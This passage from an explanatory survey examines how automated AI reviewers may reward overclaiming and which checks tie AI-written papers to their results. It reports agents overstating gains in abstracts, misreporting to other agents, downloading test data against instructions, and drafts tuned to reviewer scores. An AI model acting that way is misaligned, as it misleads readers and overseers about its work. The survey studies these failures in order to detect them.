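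Agent Laboratory scores drafts earlier, while its paper-writing stage is still working on them, so wording that appeals to the reviewer can survive into the final report. A preference for bold claims would have a more direct effect here than at any other point where scores can be used.

A third way automated reviewers may reward overclaiming is through developers, who may select for persuasive writing without meaning to if they keep whichever model or setting scores highest. Yamada and colleagues used their automated reviewer to compare versions of the system, and report that scores rose with newer language models and more computing time. Newer models could well do better science, but they probably also write better prose, and the rewriting experiments show that presentation alone can move a score by a few tenths of a point. The automated scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations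 apart.

Their reviewer uses the language model o4-mini to write five independent reviews of a paper, and a further call, in the role of an area chair, combines them into one decision. The team tested it on past ICLR submissions and compared its results with the consistency of human committees at another conference, NeurIPS, where two separate committees judged the same submissions in 2021.

| Judge | Accepts papers that the conference rejected | Rejects papers that the conference accepted | Balanced accuracy |
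|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee (against the other committee) | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers. The automated reviewer does as well as people on this measure, but it errs by being lenient, whereas the human committees were strict and each rejected many papers that the other accepted. The automated reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, roughly as many as a coin toss would. The two tests used different conferences, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference in the first column is large.

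The first column matters most for overclaiming, because papers with inflated claims belong among the rejected ones. A reviewer that accepts about half of the rejected papers gives a system little incentive to tone down its claims. But ICLR rejects papers for many kinds of faults, so this rate does not show how the reviewer treats overclaims specifically. The reviewer's predecessor recommended rejecting the dual-scale paper described earlier but overlooked a sentence that presented a worse score as an improvement.

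Human and automated judgments of the system's own papers seem to agree roughly, though few papers have been compared. On average, the automated reviewer rated papers from recent models close to borderline for a workshop. The workshop's human reviewers rated one of the three submitted papers above the bar and two below it. In an internal review, the team also judged one of the three good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. Three hand-picked papers cannot show whether the automated reviewer overrates the system's typical paper.

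### How selection by score favours the bolder draft

A toy example with invented numbers shows how a modest preference could shape what a system publishes. Suppose a system writes two drafts about the same results, a plain one and a bolder one, and submits the draft with the higher score. The reviewer scores the bolder draft 0.4 points higher on average, and each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. If the noise is normally distributed, the bolder draft wins with this probability:

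P(bolder draft wins) = Φ(0.4 / 0.71) = Φ(0.57) ≈ 71%

The invented numbers are close to those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the experiment by Vasu and colleagues, who had each model review ten papers ten times to measure how much its scores vary by chance. The table applies the formula to all six reviewers and compares its predictions with the actual results, counting half of the ties as wins for the confident version.

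| Reviewer | Average lead of the confident version | Random variation of a score | Predicted wins | Observed wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 58% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.22 | 1.24 | 55% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.31 | 0.49 | 67% | 64% |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 74% | 68% |

The simple model's estimates are slightly high for most reviewers but close enough to be useful. However, the table compares a confident draft with a very heavily hedged one. An accurate draft with ordinary wording would lose less often, or not at all with some of these reviewers.

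Averaging several reviews makes the problem worse. With five independent reviews per draft, the random variation of the average falls to 0.22 points, and the bolder draft in the toy example wins 90% of the time. Averaging reduces the noise but leaves the preference for bolder drafts, just as adding datasets left the best-run gain. Using different reviewer models may not help much either, since they tend to share preferences. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores.

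Writing more drafts also favours bold ones. If a system wrote three plain drafts and one bold one, reviewed each once and submitted the highest-scoring draft, it would submit the bold one in about 49% of cases, compared with 25% if the reviewer had no preference.

On the other hand, noise in the scores makes the reward for bolder wording hard to detect when a system changes its text in small steps. If the 0.4 points come from ten edits worth 0.04 points each, the bolder wording scores higher in only 52% of single comparisons. A system that revises one sentence at a time and checks the score after each change would barely drift towards bolder wording, unless it averaged a great many reviews.

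These calculations describe selection among drafts, which affects only the paper at hand. If a developer trained the writing model on review scores, the preference for bolder claims would carry over into every later draft. The toy example also assumes that the reviewer never notices that the bolder claims go beyond the data. A reviewer that did notice might deduct more than 0.4 points, and one that reran the code could notice more often.

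### What happens when systems revise for reviews

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found that repeated automated revision raised the scores of 36% of papers, compared with 27% when the papers were left unchanged, and that permission to invent evidence brought no further gain. Together with the finding on faithful abstracts, this suggests that the reviewers do not simply give higher scores to papers that make bigger false claims. An invented result can be inconsistent with the rest of a paper, and a reviewer may notice this even without seeing the logs.

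Written criticism can also encourage honesty. In the project by Kirgis and colleagues, harsh automated reviews led the agents to narrow their claims and add caveats, although the agents did not repair the underlying experiments. Those agents read comments and decided what to change, whereas Agent Laboratory's drafts receive a score, which favours any change that raises it. A system that used both comments and scores could produce papers with more caveats in the limitations section and bolder claims in the abstract.

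None of the studies described here directly tests whether writing for a score makes a system overclaim more. In such a test, one model would write papers from the same logs with no reviewer, with a reviewer whose comments it reads, and with a reviewer whose score selects the draft. A judge who can see the logs but doesn't know which setup produced each paper would then count the claims that exceed the results. The reviewer would need to have no access to the artifacts, since most automated reviewers have none, and the test would need enough papers to detect a modest difference.

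Each existing study lacks part of the evidence needed to tell whether automated reviewers encourage overclaiming. The rewriting experiments scored versions that people had asked to be bold or cautious, so they show what a reviewer prefers but not what a writer would do unprompted. LLM-REVal revised papers in response to reviews, but its machine-written papers had no real results for their claims to exceed, and its annotators did not examine the revisions of the human-written papers. The closest to direct evidence comes from Baumann and colleagues, who noticed unsupported interpretations in papers rewritten for a better score. However, they did not count these interpretations or compare the papers with others rewritten for a different purpose.

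## Checks that tie claims to results

Automated reviewers rarely have access to the runs behind a paper, but developers can check a draft against its code, logs and result files before they release it. The checks tried so far catch wrong numbers much more reliably than wrong conclusions.

### Rerunning every draft

Fujimura (2026) had an AI agent carry out five studies in a row and reported on all of them in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol, chose its own questions about social and environmental problems. It had to save its plans before running the experiments, log every claim with its evidence, and supply one program that regenerates all reported numbers, tables and figures without calling a language model.

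Claude Opus 5.5, from a different developer, then reviewed each first draft. It ran the program on a copy of the records, checked that the plans predated the results, and listed its findings. Each review took 20 to 73 minutes. The reported numbers reproduced for all five drafts, and one regenerated paper matched the submitted version byte for byte.

The reviewer still asked for major revisions to four of the drafts. It raised 40 findings (one critical, 25 moderate and 14 minor), and the main ones were about interpretation. Four of the studies used satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to summarise a year of satellite observations of a place.

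| Subject of the study | Leading problem in the draft | Result in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting changes in tree cover | The adjustment under test had little to correct, so its null effect was largely predictable | The adjustment did not consistently help |
| Chance that several places pass a temperature threshold together | Much of the result followed from the mathematics of the 50 forecasts used | Published forecasts for single places leave wide bounds on this chance |
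| Change in Swiss crop diversity | One database supplied both the truth and the labels for auditing it | Revisiting the same sites cut the error, but predicting no change did better still |
| Finding small wetland patches | The abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions with different results | Embeddings found more patches in the planned test, but the gain did not transfer reliably between mapping projects |
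| Matching wetlands with similar water regimes | Control runs produced changes as large as the claimed gain | The study did not establish a gain from the embeddings |

The wetland-patch abstract has the best-run problem too, introduced at the writing stage. If four independent estimates differ only by chance, the largest is on average about one standard deviation above their mean.

The last study in the table contained the only critical finding. The agent tested whether embeddings help to match wetlands when public data on terrain, surface water and drainage are already in use. Its planned controls, which used other random seeds or embeddings shuffled among locations, changed the outcome about as much as the real embeddings did. Before seeing any results, the agent had also written a rule for qualifying its claim, but it didn't apply the rule in the abstract, which presented the gain as a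 finding.

The agents adopted 29 of the 40 findings fully and 11 partly. They rewrote abstracts around the answer to the research question and added the planned conditions they had omitted. In the wetland-matching paper, the revised main result was that a gain attributable to the embeddings "was not established". This outcome is better than in AutoResearchEval, where agents reviewed their own drafts and usually left the conclusion unchanged. But Fujimura did not have the reviewer check the final versions, so it is unclear how well the new wording fits the results.

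Rerunning the agent's own code also doesn't expose bugs, because a wrong result reproduces as reliably as a correct one. Every run included the review, so the study can't show how much the review improved the papers. Two other AI models scored the final versions, but they read only the papers.

### Checking each stage of a study

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system meant to keep claims and evidence together while a study is under way. It uses a database, called an evidence graph, that covers about 50,000 computer-science papers and links methods to the baselines and datasets that researchers tested them with. The records include short quotations from the papers. XCIENTIST consults the graph when it proposes an idea and again when it chooses baselines and test conditions, so it can look up what an earlier study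 showed and under what conditions.

Each stage of the experiments has a validation contract that lists inputs, permitted changes, required files and acceptance checks. One agent does the work and another inspects the files. The next stage starts only after the files pass, and a written progress report can't substitute for them. If a method has five components, the contract requires five ablations, and any that are missing stay on record as unfinished.

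A traffic-forecasting study shows why the system compares the code with the idea. The plan was to correct the forecasts of an existing model, Graph WaveNet, but the first version replaced that model and did worse. If it had done better, a paper could have credited the gain to a correction that nobody had tested. Later versions restored Graph WaveNet and changed only the correction.

Contracts don't guarantee complete evidence, though. In another study, XCIENTIST built a memory system for AI agents that answered questions better than its baseline while processing 64% less text. Some of the ablations were unavailable, so the results support a claim about the whole system but don't show which components produced the gain.

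### How much claim drift remains

Wang and colleagues call an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its evidence claim drift. They look for it in three places: between an idea and the sources cited for it, between the idea and the code that ran, and between the experiments and the conclusion. Their published rate also includes claims that the auditor could not verify:

claim drift rate = (confirmed mismatches + unverifiable claims) / claims checked

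XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across three research tasks and the three kinds of mismatch. Three rival systems had rates from 10% to 100%, and XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons. The table adds up the published counts. Its first column counts checks, not distinct claims, because a claim can appear in more than one of the three checks.

| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Confirmed mismatches after a wider search |
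|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) |

Most of the initial gap comes from missing records. EvoScientist had about the same share of confirmed mismatches as XCIENTIST, but the auditor marked half of its claims as unverifiable. When GPT-6 Astra re-examined all 198 unverifiable cases with web access, it found support for 135 and mismatches in 35. The rivals' high drift rates therefore greatly overstate how often their claims were wrong, although XCIENTIST still did better.

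XCIENTIST's developers ran this audit themselves, using language models to extract and judge the claims. People then reviewed 20 selected cases and changed six automated labels, all to "supported". A different judge can shift such results considerably, as the second judge did for *Into the Unknown*. The systems also made different claims. XCIENTIST had about three times as many checks as any rival, and a system that splits one bold conclusion into several modest ones would probably get a lower rate. The developers did not test the system without the evidence graph or the contracts, so their results don't show which of these helps.

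### Tracing one number to its source

A simple program can do part of this checking on any paper whose result files are available. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one to find misattributed numbers. In their data, a plain search for the value accepted between 87% and 95% of the numbers that annotators could not trace to the right result.

One paper in their sample states that a measure of entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. The program first looks for values that round to 0.8749 in the files that the experiments wrote, leaving out the agent's code and notes. It finds two. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to each match:

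score = shared words / √(words around the claim × distinct words in both together)

If a sentence has nine relevant words and a label has four, with three in common, there are ten distinct words in total and the score is 3 / √(9 × 10), or about 0.32. The program requires a score of at least 0.12. The best match for 0.8749 is 0.87487, under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38.

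The program also guards against coincidence by repeating the search with ten nearby values between 0.8739 and 0.8759. It certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than all ten. None scored as high as 0.8749, so the program certified it. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000, which occurs 24 times in the agent's files. The best match is a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the number, and the annotators agreed that it came from the wrong source.

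Annotators could trace 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers the program certified to the result the paper describes. But the program certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a paper. Annotators could also trace 80 of the 126 numbers it left uncertified, so a missing certificate is no evidence of an error. A language model with the same evidence recognised far more of the traceable numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the program accepted seven. In a part of the sample not used for tuning, the two agreed on 52 numbers, 51 of which were traceable.

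A certificate shows only that a number belongs to the result the paper names. The program could therefore certify both values in the sentence where version 1 of The AI Scientist called a worse score an improvement. It could also certify the largest of four estimates, because that is a real, correctly labeled result. The program also skips whole numbers, because most are counts or years, so it would not detect that a paper reports ten seeds when only nine ran.

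Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers into papers directly from the result files, which they expect would remove most misattribution. An agent could still choose a flattering result and overstate it.

### Auditors with access to the whole record

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, report and version of its code. An audit agent, a language model with access to these records, can trace a claim, rerun an analysis or explain why the system took a particular step. The main agent in the project by Kirgis and colleagues did something similar when it caught its helpers' misreports, but this audit agent works outside the research process and answers to a person.

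The team first tested audit agents without people. It took 50 claims from a finished project and altered 25 of them to inflate the results. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965. F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of errors caught, and its maximum is 1. When the auditor had only the report, its score fell to 0.268, so it depended almost entirely on the records.

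In one case, an omission was harder to find than wrong numbers. The team had removed a warning from a rival coding agent's report. The agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to measure its final performance. All three auditors missed the removal because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Overclaims that depend on a missing caveat may often be similarly hard to detect.

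In a second test, people had one hour to find errors that the team had planted in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four had only the paper and the code, and four others also had an audit agent and the saved records.

| | Paper and code | With audit agent and records |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
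| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The abstract of *DiscoveryAgent* reports this as 14 times more errors found, but the first group had only one match, and a second would have halved the ratio. The second group also had more records, so the test can't separate the value of the audit agent from that of the records. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary. The reviewers also had to watch for false alarms from the auditor. In one session, it withdrew a claim of a numerical error after a participant pointed to evidence in a figure.

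Audit agents also found unplanned problems. One traced suspiciously convenient data to test data that the research agent had downloaded against instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The team went back to the previous checkpoint and repeated the work with stricter controls. In a genetics project, the system had reported that a group of genes was rich in potential drug targets. With an audit agent's help, the researchers corrected for some genes having been studied more than others, and only the association with small-molecule drugs held up.

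### Experiments designed to refute a claim

An auditor can only examine the experiments that took place. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that an agent should also run tests that would refute its own claim if the claim were an artefact. These could check for confounding, biased samples, measurement errors or results that depend on an arbitrary choice of analysis. They argue that people often skipped such tests because they took too much time, and that this excuse no longer holds if an agent can run them with almost no effort.

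Researchers gave two agents the same American health survey to show how easily an agent can find support for a claim. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both could use only defensible methods. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 points lower). The second found no evidence of a link.

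The two results conflict less than the conclusions do. The second agent reported its estimate per nanomole. Rescaled to 10 nanomoles, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the small effect that the first one found. A fair paper would report both analyses and conclude that any link is tiny on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27.

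Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues that already designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis. Running many tests normally raises the risk of a false positive. POPPER converts each test result into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. It can multiply the e-values from successive tests, and if there is no effect, the product reaches 20 at most 5% of the time.

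However, POPPER works only with existing databases, and in one case it wrongly treated a significant genetic association as evidence that a gene has a regulatory role. Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments as well, and argue that claims in empirical science should count as hypotheses until such experiments confirm them. Confirming claims this way is easier in machine learning, where an agent can often run the decisive experiment itself, for example by giving the baseline as many seeds as the new method.

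They did not test whether their proposal makes papers more accurate. Fujimura's wetland-matching study suggests that refuting experiments aren't enough on their own. The agent had planned and run controls that undermined its claim, but it still presented the gain in its abstract until a reviewer objected.

### What a check on figures would need

None of these teams tested whether its checks catch misleading figures. Fujimura's program regenerates each figure from the records, but a bar chart whose axis starts at 90 would keep that axis. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program reads text and tables, not images. XCIENTIST illustrates its article last, after auditing and revising it, so the audit can't cover the images. It makes them by giving an image generator a description that includes a "key message". That may be adequate for diagrams, but not for plots of results. Feedback from an image-reading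 model wouldn't be enough, since it can't reveal data that the plotting script left out.

Checking a figure would require the plotted data. The plotting script could save every value it draws, before and after smoothing, along with the run that produced it. A program could then recompute the values from the logs. The saved data would also help to check descriptions of curves. For example, "converges faster" could mean that a method reaches a given loss in fewer training steps, which a program can calculate for every seed.

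A program that checks a paper's claims against its results would need a list of all runs with their seeds, including those that crashed or that the agent abandoned. The list should come from the software that launches the jobs or from a plan written beforehand. Claude Fable 5, for example, checked for missing experiments against a list that already lacked them, so the check could not find them. With a complete list, a program could check whether both methods had the same number of runs, what the error bars represent, and whether a "representative" curve came from the middle run or the best one.

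A figure checker would need axis rules that depend on the type of chart. These could require bars to start at zero, and the same scale on panels that readers are likely to compare. The rule-based program that Tonglet and colleagues tested had no rules for smoothing or missing seeds.

Suppose a bar chart shows one run of the invented classifier from the first section at 90.9%, next to one baseline run at 90.1%, on an axis that starts at 90. With the plotted data, the run list and the axis rules, a program could report that the chart omits four baseline runs, including one that beat the classifier, has no error bars, and has a lie factor of about 900. If the run list also contained three other datasets, the program could report that the chart omits them. To judge whether they belong there, the program would need a plan, written before the results came in, that states what the system set out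 to test.
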